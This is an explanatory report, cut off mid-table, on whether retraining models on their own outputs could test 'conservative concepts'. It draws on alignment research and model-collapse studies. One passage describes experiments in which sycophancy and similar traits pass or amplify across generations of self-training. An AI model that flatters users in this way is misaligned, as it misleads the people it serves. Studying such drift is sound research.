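# Retraining models on their own outputs as a test of conservative concepts

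## What is a conservative concept, and why retrain a model on its own outputs to look for one?

A machine learning system trained on examples of a category learns a version of that category, which researchers call a learned concept. The examples never fully determine the concept. Two systems can agree about every screwdriver in a training set and still disagree about an object two millimetres long that has a handle and a blade. A conservative concept is a learned concept that stays narrow in such cases. It is fairly simple and accepts few things beyond clear instances, but it still leaves room for instances that nobody has made before.

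A separate line of research studies what happens to a model when its training data comes from earlier versions of itself. This now happens by accident, because text written by language models makes up a growing part of the web, and on purpose, because developers also use models to generate training data. If a concept is simple and tight, one might expect a model that relearns it from the concept's own instances to get the same concept back. Retraining would then test whether a concept is conservative without anyone having to list the strange cases in advance.

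### Screwdrivers, odd numbers and burritos

The term "conservative concept" comes from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI safety. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed conservative concepts among eight open problems. They began from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimization will often push the others to extreme values. A concept learned from examples easily becomes such an objective, because it depends on whichever features happened to separate the examples and ignores the rest.

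In their illustration, a system receives detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must then make screwdrivers. Its operators want fairly average ones. But very tiny screwdrivers may be cheaper and easier to produce, and the simplest description that separates the two groups may well include them, because nothing in the data requires the description to specify size. The concept therefore should not be as simple as possible, but it should not be as small as possible either. The smallest concept that fits the data contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and since the system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it would have to report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

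Yudkowsky illustrates the same choice with numbers in *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital. Someone with a category in mind says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is simple. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and is slightly longer, but it covers nine numbers instead of infinitely many. "All primes between 3 and 19" covers seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" covers the fewest, but Yudkowsky does not count it as simple, and it allows no new members.

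A reader of a companion page, Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, questioned that ranking. The reader asked whether the bare list is more complex than the primes, since a rule about primes must include the definition of a prime. The objection is reasonable for a list of four numbers, but a list of four hundred would clearly be more complex than the rule. Simplicity depends on the language in which a learner writes its rules, and so on the learner's prior, which is its preference among concepts before it sees any data.

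The burrito problem shows why the narrower rule is useful. An AI system has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after receiving five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples. If it learns the simplest rule that separates them, nothing excludes poison unless a poisoned burrito was among the negative examples. Even if those included burritos with botulinum toxin and ricin, the rule may still admit one with radioactive iodine. A conservative rule relies instead on the positive examples, which people can collect without imagining every poison. The five burritos were all harmless, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude harmful ones. Yudkowsky wants the rule to apply to burritos rather than pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one.

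A narrow rule that stays close to the examples keeps whatever they share, including accidental features. Stuart Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* illustrates this with an admittedly contrived case. A distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain, every example burrito is made from those ingredients, and the system learns the extra radioactivity as part of what a burrito is.

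Taylor and colleagues reviewed existing methods and found none that clearly worked. Training a classifier and then asking for the object it accepts most confidently leads toward edge cases, and labeling those cases correctly still leaves others to find. Another option is to train a generator against a critic until the critic cannot tell the generator's products from the originals. That may be infeasible because a system can often detect finer differences than it can control. For example, it may not have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers. They were also unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, and whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a class whose members share something beyond matching people's intuitions.

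### Is it only a penalty on false positives?

A deflationary answer appeared in the discussion under the Arbital entry. A false positive is something a classifier accepts and should have rejected. One reader asked whether a conservative concept boundary is just a classifier that avoids false positives while staying simple. Yudkowsky pushed back a little: every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives, and the trouble lies in training data that is ambiguous in ways its makers do not know about. A later participant took the exchange to point to a simple classifier with a heavy charge for false positives, and wrote down a loss for it:

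$$100(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{false positive rate} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{false negative rate} + \lambda\cdot\text{complexity}$$

Yudkowsky's worry about ambiguous data applies to this formula too, as the number example shows. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so both error rates are zero. Only the complexity term remains, and the simplest rule scores best. Raising the factor from 100 to a million changes nothing, because it multiplies zero. The penalty has an effect only if the negative examples already include the strange cases, and the original problem was that they didn't.

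*Open-Category Classification*, a forum post that starts from Yudkowsky's burrito example, proposes a penalty that does not depend on labels. It would penalize the volume of input space that a class covers, in addition to the usual penalties for error and complexity. The new penalty would count infinitely many points for "all odd numbers" but only nine for "odd numbers between 3 and 19". This is probably the most direct way to express "small but simple" in a loss function. It remains a proposal without experiments, and the volume is hard to measure because nobody can enumerate the space of possible color images, and the amount of space a class takes up depends on how one represents the inputs.

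The participant who wrote the formula also named a fallback. If conservatism is anything more than a false-positive penalty, the difference should run through ambiguity detection, where a learner notices that its data leaves a case open and declines to answer. Taylor and colleagues had suggested something close to this, defining the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* (2016) works out one version. The system uses its classifier on a point $x$ with probability

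$$\pi(x) = \min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise refers the question to a person. Here $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the probabilities of the point in training and in use, and $d$ is a constant that Taylor sets to minimize the worst-case cost. A point that is far likelier in use than it was in training mostly goes to the person. Taylor notes that the analysis does not cover decisions that affect which points arrive later. A model that trains on its own outputs is in that position all the time.

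In comments on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that conservative concepts need special work. He supposed that people have some process for judging whether something is a burrito, and that the learner is rewarded according to that judgment. A learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" can then use it to get the reward, so good behavior follows without a theory of conservatism. Yudkowsky was less sure that ordinary learning would lead to the right behavior. Given fresh burritos as positive examples and stale ones as negative, a system that maximizes the probability of "burrito" might remove every trace of staleness and keep going in that direction, until the result is nothing a person would recognize. The disagreement depends largely on how good the judging process is. When a model learns only from itself, there is no such process, so Christiano's approach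 isn't available even if it works elsewhere.

### Rules, distributions and two kinds of unusual case

So far a concept has mostly meant a membership rule, as in a classifier, but it can also mean a distribution over examples, as in a generator. Taylor takes the second view in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, where a system learns a probability distribution $b$ over burritos and makes a new one by sampling from it. The rule "odd numbers between 3 and 19" includes 7 but doesn't specify how often it should come up, as a distribution would. Getting a rule from a distribution requires someone to pick a cutoff, because many generators give every possible output at least a tiny probability.

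Taylor also measures how far a producing distribution $f$ is from the natural distribution $b$ by its "bits of unnaturalness", the largest value of $\log_2 (f(x)/b(x))$ over all burritos $x$. If this value is $u$, no burrito is more than $2^u$ times as likely under $f$ as under $b$, so the expected harm from sampling $f$ is at most $2^u$ times the expected harm from sampling $b$. This bound holds even if nobody knows which burritos are harmful. But Taylor concedes that keeping $u$ small is very restrictive, because every new way of making burritos yields ones that the old ways would almost never have produced.

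Taylor's difficulty comes from grouping together two kinds of improbable thing, edge cases and rare valid cases. Let $K$ be the things that the people who taught the concept meant to include, and let $C$ be the things the learned concept accepts. An edge case is a member of $C$ outside $K$, such as a screwdriver too small for anyone to hold. A rare valid case is a member of $K$ in the tail, the low-probability region of the distribution, such as a jeweller's screwdriver. A learner that has only frequencies to go on can identify both only as unusual.

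*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a formal counterpart in learning theory. A generator receives random strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. It is consistent if, as the data grows, it eventually stops producing strings that are outside the language or in its training set. It has breadth if it eventually covers every string in the language that it has not yet received. A model that can only output "I am a language model" never produces a false string, but it lacks breadth. The paper proves that for a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, no algorithm achieves both properties for most collections of candidate languages. If the generator also receives negative examples, which are strings from outside the language, both properties are achievable for any countable collection.

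The theorem concerns full breadth, and accepting slightly less breadth makes the problem easier. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) constructed an algorithm whose outputs eventually all belong to the language and still make up a positive fraction of it. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), how much more breadth a generator can gain by tolerating some errors is still an open question. For conservatism, this means that when all the examples are positive, excluding what does not belong competes with keeping what rarely occurs. However, the theory assumes that the true language has a sharp boundary, and the people who teach the concept "burrito" have never drawn one around it.

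Model collapse is the degradation of models that train on earlier models' output, and it mostly means losing rare valid cases. The first results, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), showed the tails of the distribution disappearing first. Such losses can affect some groups of people in particular. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays the argument that low-resource languages and marginalized communities are often found in these sparse regions of the data. Because a conservative concept is meant to exclude edge cases, the narrowing that counts as damage in research on model collapse can look like success in research on conservative concepts.

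The terminology makes this distinction hard to see. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. One is the loss of real tail data, meaning rare valid cases. Another is the appearance of hallucinated data that the real distribution does not support, which is much closer to edge cases. Either can happen without the other. Schaeffer and colleagues use "edge cases" for events in the tail of the real data, which this report calls rare valid cases.

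### One generation of the loop

A self-consuming loop is a sequence of models, each trained partly or wholly on the outputs of earlier ones. In each generation, a model trains on a data set, which is real in the first generation. The model then produces new examples or, if it is a classifier, labels unlabeled items. Sometimes a person, a reward model or another classifier keeps only some of these outputs, which is called selection. The next model trains on the remaining outputs, either alone (replacement) or together with all earlier data (accumulation).

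*Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* (2026) describes a loop of this kind with language models. The researchers trained an initial model on a small set of texts that showed some trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism. They sampled new texts from the result, trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those, and repeated, so a trait could pass from one generation to the next only through the texts. The traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs with free-form documents showed amplification. The researchers scored how strongly a trait showed, which doesn't measure what a concept includes, because a sycophancy score can stay the same while the range of remarks that the model treats as flattery changes.

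A change in a learned concept over such a loop is a kind of concept drift, but in most of machine learning the term refers to a change in the world while the model stays fixed. *Drift Happens* (2026) gives the standard definition, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so that the same input deserves a different label at a different time. Research on data streams defines a concept more broadly, as the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in that distribution as drift. In a self-consuming loop, the correct labels stay the same while the model changes as it is retrained on its own outputs.

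*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) links the two senses. It separates changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from changes that a deployed model causes, which it calls performative drift. In performative drift, the model still alters the world it predicts, whereas a retraining loop can run on a single computer and alter only the next training set.

Small departures can add up over generations. Suppose each generation's distribution is at most $u$ bits unnatural relative to the one before. After $t$ generations, Taylor's measure guarantees only that the distribution is at most $tu$ bits unnatural relative to the original, and the bound on expected harm has grown by a factor of $2^{tu}$. This is a worst case, and errors may cancel, but a concept that passes inspection after one round may still fail after twenty.

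### The conjecture

The number example suggests why a conservative concept might survive this loop better than a loose one. Suppose the model passes on only instances of its concept. The negative examples 4, 14 and 28 set the boundary of "all odd numbers". Without them in the next round, the simplest rule that covers a handful of odd numbers is "all numbers", so a learner that prefers the simplest rule drifts to that. The limits of "odd numbers between 3 and 19" are set by its own smallest and largest members, so a learner that always picks the narrowest range of odd numbers covering its examples (a small case of what theorists call the closure algorithm) can recover the range from members alone.

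Retraining will not recover the range every time. If the model draws twenty numbers uniformly at random from the nine it accepts, there is about an 18 percent chance that 3 or 19 never appears and the range shrinks. The claim therefore needs a tolerance. It also needs a fixed retraining loop, because "all odd numbers" would survive too if the model passed on labelled negatives along with its positives, or if the learner could only consider odd numbers.

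With those provisos, the conjecture is that conservative concepts are stable under self-retraining and loose ones are not. Let $A$ be the learner, $C$ a concept, $S$ a sample of examples or labels produced by a model holding $C$, and $d$ a measure of distance between concepts. Then $C$ is stable for one generation if the relearned concept $A(S)$ satisfies $d(A(S), C) \le \varepsilon$ with high probability, and stable over many generations if the relearned concept stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original $C$ throughout.

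A test of conservatism requires that conservative concepts stay stable and that loose ones drift. If a conservative concept drifts, the test raises a false alarm, which wastes effort. Passing a loose concept because it is stable is worse, since people would then trust a concept that still lets in the tiny screwdriver or the poisoned burrito. The definition also includes the learner $A$, so the result of a run may reflect the learner as much as the concept.

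As of late 2026, nobody seems to have proposed this test in print. The nearest precedent is *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, in which the alignment researcher Quintin Pope worries that repeated training on self-curated data will cause semantic drift, so that a model's words no longer mean what they used to. He calls for benchmarks of stable self-modification but does not discuss conservative concepts. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) introduces a notion of "recursive stability" for self-consuming loops, but uses it to explain why some loops collapse and others do not.

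The conjecture is therefore best treated as a question that connects research on conservative concepts with research on model collapse. There are many examples of conservative concepts but no agreed definition. If the concepts that stay stable under retraining turned out to be the ones people call conservative, that would be some evidence that conservative concepts are a natural kind. Researchers studying model collapse have measured models over many generations, but mostly by comparing them with real data, which shows what a model has lost and much less about what else it would accept.

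## Does repeated regeneration shrink a concept or distort it?

Repeated regeneration both shrinks and distorts a concept. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output. The sample tends to leave out rare cases, so the concept shrinks. Each generation also fits its sample imperfectly, and the next one learns those errors, so the concept can come to include things that never belonged to it.

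Shrinking and distortion are easiest to separate when each round's outputs replace the previous training data, without selection, and no real data are used after the first round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this fully synthetic training, as opposed to partially synthetic training, which also uses the original data.

### Three small cases of shrinkage

Suppose a concept covers several kinds of screwdriver, and the learner records how often each kind appears and then generates new examples at those frequencies. A kind with probability $p$ is missing from a sample of $n$ examples only if every draw misses it, which happens with probability

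$$(1-p)^n$$

A kind with probability $p = 0.01$ has about a 37 percent chance of being missing from a sample of $n = 100$ examples. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can learn it. If a concept starts with 100 equally likely kinds and each generation passes on 100 examples, about 37 kinds vanish in the first round. After ten rounds about 16 are left.

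A kind that starts at 1 percent of the examples has an expected frequency of 1 percent in every later generation, because most runs lose it entirely while a few produce more and more of it. Shumailov and colleagues show that the loop stops changing only when every example is the same, since chance can still remove a kind as long as a sample contains more than one. The probability that a given kind is the one that remains equals its original frequency. If jeweller's screwdrivers make up 1 percent of the original examples, they therefore have a 99 percent chance of disappearing and a 1 percent chance of becoming the whole concept.

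How long a category lasts depends on how common it was at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original data is still present after $k$ generations with probability at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. Calculated from their recursion, the chance of lasting 100 generations is about 2 percent for a word that occurred once and about 86 percent for a word that occurred 100 times. They derived their bounds for single words, but the bounds also held in simulations with models of short word sequences that generated a million tokens per round. Repeated retraining therefore removes most words below a certain count and keeps most words above it. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, reports the same pattern from earlier theoretical work, in which the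 tail is cut off rather than thinned throughout.

Whether a lost kind can return depends on the learner. A learner that reserves a little probability for kinds missing from its training data can produce a lost kind again, but it will also produce some kinds that never existed.

The second case is a concept with a continuous range, such as the length of a screwdriver. Suppose lengths follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In each generation the learner fits a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since a sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is slightly too small on average:

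$$E\left[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

After $t$ generations, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^t$ of the original. With $n = 100$ examples per generation, that leaves 37 percent after 100 generations. The median run keeps less, about 13 percent, because a few runs with unusually large variance pull up the average.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the starting value. With 100 examples per generation, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its starting variance after 100 generations. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that the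 variance goes to zero with probability one even with the unbiased estimator. The correction does slow the collapse. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates make this kind of decline worse for several common distributions, and proposes a way to remove the bias from deep generative models.

As the Gaussian narrows, each generation also moves its mean by a random step with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$. Under maximum likelihood the steps shrink along with the spread, and their variances add up to exactly $\sigma_0^2$, the original variance. The concept therefore contracts to a point that typically lies about one original standard deviation from the original mean. A concept of screwdrivers that are 20 centimetres long, give or take 5, might end up as screwdrivers of exactly 25 centimetres. That length is still valid, so the concept has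 lost nearly all its members but gained no wrong ones. In some runs the mean drifts further and ends on a length that was very rare at the start.

In the third case the concept is "everything from 0 to $\theta$". The model draws $n$ numbers uniformly from that range, and the learner takes the largest number it sees as the new upper limit. The $n$ numbers divide the range into $n+1$ gaps with equal expected length, and the learner loses the last gap:

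$$E\left[\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t\right] = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\theta_t$$

With 100 examples per generation, the expected limit after 100 generations is again 37 percent of the original.

This is the closure algorithm again, the most conservative learner possible for such ranges, because any smaller range would exclude an example it was given. It never accepts a number outside the original concept in any generation, but it is unstable because its limit can fall and cannot rise. With 100 examples per generation, the expected limit stays within 5 percent of the original for only about five generations. With 10,000 examples, it stays within that margin for about 500. The conjecture that conservative concepts survive retraining therefore fails here unless it specifies a sample size and a number of generations.

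Multiplying the largest example by $(n+1)/n$ repairs the shrinkage by keeping the expected limit at $\theta$. With 100 examples per generation, most runs are still within about 10 percent of $\theta$ after 100 generations. But the repaired limit is above $\theta$ about 63 percent of the time in the first round, and after 100 generations about half of all runs accept numbers that the original concept excluded. The repaired learner is more stable because it goes beyond its examples, which a conservative learner does not do.

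The shrinkage factor also does not depend on $\theta$. Suppose people meant to teach the numbers from 0 to 10, and one model learned that range while another learned 0 to 1,000. Both lose the same expected fraction of their range in each generation, so a test of relative drift would score them the same. A test of absolute drift would show more drift in the looser concept, but only because its range started out wider.

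### Why sampling error is not enough

All three kinds of shrinkage become slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues showed that the number of generations a Gaussian takes to lose its spread grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, and concluded that collapse could be very slow in practice if models estimate their data nearly optimally. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) agree that variance takes an extremely large number of rounds to become negligible, but add that the quality and diversity of generated images decline much faster.

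In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained each image model on 70,000 images generated by the previous one. By the Gaussian formula, five rounds at that sample size should remove less than 0.01% of the variance, but the images had visibly deteriorated by the fifth generation.

The Gaussian model assumes that the learner can represent the data exactly and finds the best fit, which no neural network does. It also has only two parameters, and 70,000 examples are plenty to estimate them. A distribution over images has far more detail, most of which must be learned from only a few examples.

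### Errors that add wrong members

The first systematic account of these errors is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*. They had originally called the effect "model dementia" and renamed it "model collapse" after readers objected that the term trivialized the illness. The preprint named two sources of error. Statistical error comes from finite samples, and functional approximation error comes mainly from models that cannot represent the distribution they are meant to learn. When the work appeared in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues listed three:

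- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples and disappears as the samples grow.
- Functional expressivity error comes from a family of models that does not contain the true distribution.
- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data.

They regard statistical error as primary because it recurs at every resampling. The other two errors can remove members from a concept, but can also add them by assigning probability to things outside the original distribution.

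Their example of an expressivity error is a single Gaussian fitted to data from two. If the data form two equal clusters, centred on −4 and 4, each with variance 1, the best single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 17. It makes values near 0 about 700 times as probable as they were in the data, and 0 becomes the most typical member of the concept. With unlimited samples and perfect training, this error occurs only once. Every later generation fits a Gaussian to data from a Gaussian and recovers it exactly, so the distorted concept remains stable.

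To see how the errors combine in a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation for every block, which gave a synthetic data set as large as the original. The next model trained on those continuations and wrote its own for the model after it. This continued for nine generations, in five runs with different random seeds.

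Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. In the loop without real training data, perplexity rose again by 20 to 28 points, so the models kept part of what they had learned. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

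Shumailov and colleagues used the first model, which was trained on real data, to score the texts that the models produced. Over the generations, more and more of the texts were very probable under the first model, but a long tail of texts that it would almost never have produced also appeared. The concept had lost rare valid text and gained text that does not belong in an encyclopedia. For example, given a passage about who designed English parish church towers, the first model continued with cathedrals and revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

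Many of the outputs were repetitive, so the researchers also tried penalizing repetition. The penalty pushed the models toward less probable continuations, which the next generation then learned. Other faults still accumulated, and perplexity ended up at double the original level.

Part of the shift toward probable text comes from how the models wrote rather than what they had learned, because they used a beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. Every generation of models also continued the same real passages, so the generated text always depended partly on real text. In their 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues were more cautious about language models than in the later article, and reported only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned models.

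*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates four sources of error in training and sampling diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It shows that one of these errors, truncation (cutting the process short), alone makes the generated distribution drift progressively away from the data, even when every round of training includes some fresh real data. A small systematic error can therefore cause drift even without the random losses of the three small cases.

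### Sampling closer to the typical

Alemohammad and colleagues measured wrongly gained and lost members separately, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, so a drop in precision means the concept is taking in wrong members. Recall is the share of real images that lie within the range of what the model generates, so a drop in recall means the concept is losing valid members.

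"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" describes a series of face-generating StyleGAN2 models, each after the first trained from scratch on 70,000 faces made by its predecessor. A faint cross-hatched texture grew stronger with each generation until it covered the faces. The paper suggests that the model's architecture may cause the texture. None of the real photographs had it, so the repeated retraining had added it to the concept of a face. Precision and recall both fell.

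In a diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, the concepts also lost members and gained wrong ones. Although the researchers told the model which digit to draw, its digits were illegible by the tenth generation, and the ten clusters they had formed were merging into one.

The results changed when the models sampled with a bias toward their most typical outputs, which developers often do because typical images look better. Alemohammad and colleagues describe the bias with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias and 0 means the model produces only its most typical outputs. For a Gaussian, $\lambda$ multiplies the variance before each round of sampling. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the expected variance falls to at most 17 percent of its original value after five rounds, however large the samples are.

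In the image models, the sampling bias raised precision but made recall fall faster. Digits sampled with $\lambda = 0.8$ still looked realistic after ten generations, but by then the model was drawing little more than one version of each digit. Its concept of a seven had shrunk to exclude nearly all the sevens it once covered, while coming to include few images that weren't sevens.

Sampling near the typical is a conservative policy for a generator, and here it kept out the illegible digits, as a conservative concept is supposed to do. It also made the concept's size much less stable, as happens with the learner that takes the largest example it has seen as its limit. In both cases caution protects against edge cases but loses rare valid ones, and retraining repeats the loss in every generation. Selection by people or by a reward model can favour qualities other than typicality, and may shift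 a concept in a different direction.

Whether a concept appears to shrink also depends on the measure. In a further experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues used data with 25 separate clusters, and the models gradually lost clusters over 2,000 generations. Recall tracked this loss more smoothly than overall variance did. Variance depends largely on how far apart the remaining clusters are, so a concept can lose many clusters and still look broad.

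### Losing the inside while keeping the outline

Shi and colleagues found a kind of shrinkage that checking the concept's outer limits would miss. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images, with each model learning only from its predecessor's output. They measured the distance from each generated image to the nearest image in the training set, then averaged these distances into a generalization score. The score is high when a model makes new images and near zero when it copies training images.

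The score fell almost exponentially over the generations. Models that began with 32,768 real images made new images at first, but after several generations they could only reproduce their training data. Models that began with 1,024 real images copied their training data from the start. Between those two sizes, starting with more real images delayed the shift to copying.

The number of training images stayed the same in every round, so a shortage of images cannot explain the change. Shi and colleagues estimated the entropy of each training set from the distances between neighbouring images. Entropy fell steadily as the images gathered into many tight clusters. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalization score, while variance was a much weaker predictor. Plotted in two dimensions, the images still covered roughly the same region after 21 rounds, but they left much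 of its interior empty.

Shi and colleagues do not claim to explain why entropy falls, but the case of the missing screwdrivers suggests part of an answer. If a model only copies its training images at random, each image is its own category and occurs once. About 37 percent of the images then drop out in the first round, and about 16 percent are left after ten rounds, whether the set contains a thousand images or a million. Large samples therefore don't protect these images the way they protect a word that occurs thousands of times. This reasoning applies only after a model has begun to copy, so it may explain how the decline continues but not how it starts.

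A diffusion model that copies its training images is much like the concept that contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. It excludes almost everything new, valid or not. Such a model would score highly on a test of conservative concepts that rewarded only narrowness.

Language models can contract too, although the available evidence shows them contracting more slowly. *SIGMA* (2026) followed a loop over 50 generations, using 1,000 short passages from a technical corpus, and measured how widely the outputs spread in the representation of a fixed sentence encoder. In one version, every generation restarted from the same base model, so changes in the weights could not build up, while the share of synthetic text in the training data grew. The outputs still contracted, mildly but consistently, which shows that contraction can pass from one generation to the next through the data alone.

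### Fluent text and failing facts

A model that answers questions has learned at least two concepts: what an answer looks like and which answers are true. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, found that a model can lose one while keeping the other. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, for up to 14 generations, starting from 8,000 passages of Wikipedia text. After each generation they tested the model on 500 exam questions from five subjects, including world religions and American history. In one version of the experiment, the models trained only on synthetic continuations.

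Keisha and colleagues describe three stages. At first the model answers reliably. Then its accuracy falls while it still follows the required format and expresses high confidence, a state they call "confidently wrong". Finally its answers lose all coherence and accuracy drops to 28 percent or less, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The fully synthetic loop entered the second stage within a few generations and went on to the third. Loops that included real text reached the second stage later.

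One example question asks what two allied social groups in ancient India both opposed. The correct answer is Brahminic orthodoxy. In the fully synthetic loop, the second-generation model answered "legalistic asceticism" with a probability of 81 percent. By the sixth generation the model produced a fragment about a Christian community, and by the eleventh, gibberish. But the original model had also answered wrongly, and the first generation of retraining happened to correct it, so the average over 500 questions is better evidence than the results for any single question.

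In the middle stage, the model's concept of a true answer has lost some right answers and gained wrong ones, because a model that no longer produces the right answer but still has to reply will give a wrong one. Its concept of a well-formed answer has hardly changed, so someone who checked only whether its replies were still fluent and in the right format would conclude that the model was stable.

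The apparent speed of the drift depended on the prompt format. In a run with half synthetic and half real text, accuracy on history questions fell to chance by about the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about the eighth with short-answer prompts. Changing the loop's subject had a larger effect. When Keisha and colleagues ran it on passages about world religions and tested the model on that subject, accuracy fell about 15 times more slowly than with general text. A concept may therefore look much more stable when the loop keeps producing material related to it.

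These results come from one model with a billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues write in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that the evidence on how often and how badly language models collapse is fragmented, partly because studies measure collapse in different ways.

### Losing the features that matter

The loops so far have passed on examples, but a loop can also pass on labels, which can change which features a concept depends on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied a common procedure for data with very many features. Before a model is fitted, a screening step ranks the features by how strongly each is related to the labels and keeps a fixed number of them. When earlier models supply the labels, the screening step ranks features by their relation to those models' output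 rather than to the truth.

In their mathematical version, the true label depends on a few of $p$ features. Each generation labels $r$ new inputs, where $r$ is smaller than $p$. Many linear rules fit so few inputs equally well, and the next model adopts the one with the smallest coefficients. Such a model keeps only the part of the old rule that the $r$ inputs happen to reveal. If the features are uncorrelated, the expected signal after $g$ generations is

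$$\left(\frac{r}{p}\right)^g w_0$$

where $w_0$ holds the true coefficients. With 1,000 features and 500 inputs per generation, the signal halves each time and is down to about a tenth of a percent after ten generations.

Uniform shrinkage preserves the order of the expected coefficients, so the relevant features still rank first on average. But the screening step uses a finite sample, and sampling noise eventually overwhelms the remaining signal. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features and no noise in the generated labels, the selection becomes random. If three of 1,000 features matter and the screening step keeps 20, the chance of keeping all three is then about seven in a million. Correlated features can make the outcome worse because some of the signal spreads to irrelevant features, which may then rank above relevant ones. In that case, a larger screening sample would only reproduce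 the wrong order more reliably.

Zhang and Chen also tested the effect on a riboflavin data set with 71 observations and measurements of 4,088 genes. They used a nonlinear model to produce the labels and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data. All three screening methods they tried drifted away from the genes they would have selected with the real labels. Zhang and Chen then fitted new models to the drifted selections using real labels. These models predicted worse than models built on the original selections, because screening had already removed relevant genes.

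Because the number of selected features is fixed, every relevant feature that drops out is replaced by an irrelevant one. The two errors have opposite effects on a membership rule. Losing a relevant feature widens the concept and lets in edge cases. For example, a screwdriver concept that no longer depends on size cannot exclude a screwdriver two millimetres long. Adding an irrelevant feature can exclude valid cases for an accidental reason, as the extra carbon-14 did in Armstrong's burritos.

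## How much of the drift comes from the design of the loop?

Much of the drift depends on the loop's design rather than the concept. The same learner may lose most of its concept when each round's outputs replace the earlier data, but hardly change when the loop keeps that data.

If a learner's concept runs from 0 up to the largest number it has seen, its upper limit keeps falling under replacement. Under accumulation, the limit stays fixed after the first generation, because the largest number in the real data remains in every later training set and the model never generates anything above it. The same holds for any closure algorithm whose model generates only members of its concept, because the smallest concept that covers the real data also covers everything the model generates.

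Accumulation preserves whatever the first sample contained, but it cannot supply the rare kinds that the sample missed.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two designs with small language models. They started from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model wrote a new data set of the same size, and a newly initialized model then trained either on that set alone or on all the sets so far. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At 1.0 the model samples from its learned probabilities, and at 0.3 it seldom picks anything unlikely. For a model with 9 million parameters, the losses they report correspond to these perplexities on held-out stories:

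| Loop | Temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | – |
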